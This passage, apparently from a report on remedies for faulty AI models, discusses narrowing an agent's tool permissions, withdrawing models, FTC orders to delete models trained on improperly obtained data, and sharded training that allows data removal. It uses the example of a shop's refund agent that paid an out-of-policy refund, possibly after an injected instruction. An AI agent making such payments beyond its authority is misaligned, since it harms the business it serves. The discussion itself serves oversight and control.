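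Narrower permissions suit the headphones case better. The shop could change its refund tool to reject refunds for purchases more than 30 days old unless a staff member has entered an approval. This would have stopped the payment whether the agent had misread the policy, been given an old one, followed an injected instruction or learned to accept customers' claims. It would also have stopped a payment caused by a software bug if the faulty code used the same tool. The shop would have to update the check whenever its policy changed, and the agent might still promise refunds that it could no longer pay.

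A fixed rule like this is harder to write for open-ended work. A programming agent needs broad access to be useful, and nobody can list every harmful way to use that access. The developers may then have to withdraw the model until they understand the fault. They can switch off a model that runs only on their own servers, but they cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

Developers can withdraw a model without deleting it. If they keep the weights in secure storage, they can still run new tests, whereas deletion destroys evidence that they may need later. They should also save the current prompts, tools and documents before applying any of these remedies, because even a small change to the prompt can make the original failure impossible to reproduce.

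### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models completely. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this because of improperly obtained data, not because a model misbehaved. Its orders are relevant here because they deal with a similar problem, a model built partly from data that should not have been there.

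According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to destroy algorithms derived from people's information. In the next case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

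The order gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explains. A model would have to be deleted even if 99% of its training data was lawful, so nobody has to estimate how much the unlawful data contributed. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied.

Two later orders were similar. In March 2022 the FTC announced a settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's information without their parents' permission. Its owner, WW International, had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. In December 2023 the FTC proposed an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition images and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

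These orders can also deter companies from collecting data illegally and stop them profiting from it, so they are not purely a response to the difficulty of separating good data from bad. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes, for example, that the FTC did not allege that Kurbo had trained any algorithm on the children's data.

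Still, the orders show that being unable to separate the data can be expensive. A company that loses a model because of 1% of its data can train a new one on the other 99%, but this costs almost as much as the original training because, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out, retraining from scratch discards all the earlier training. Some methods guarantee removal with less retraining, but developers usually have to build them into the original training process.

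*AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes one such method. Developers divide the data into parts, train a smaller model on each and average the results. To remove some data, they drop the model trained on it. If the refund shop divided its transcripts into ten parts by source and the faulty ones all came from one source, it could keep nine of its ten models. If it divided them at random and 30 were faulty, each part would have only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of containing no faulty transcripts, so the shop would probably have to retrain nearly every model. The method works best when developers record where their data came from before they divide it.

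The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in March that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

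The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company deleted the OkCupid user photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It is unknown whether models derived from the deleted ones still exist elsewhere. Even deletion depends on a training record, because a company has to know which models it trained on the data and which later models it built from those.
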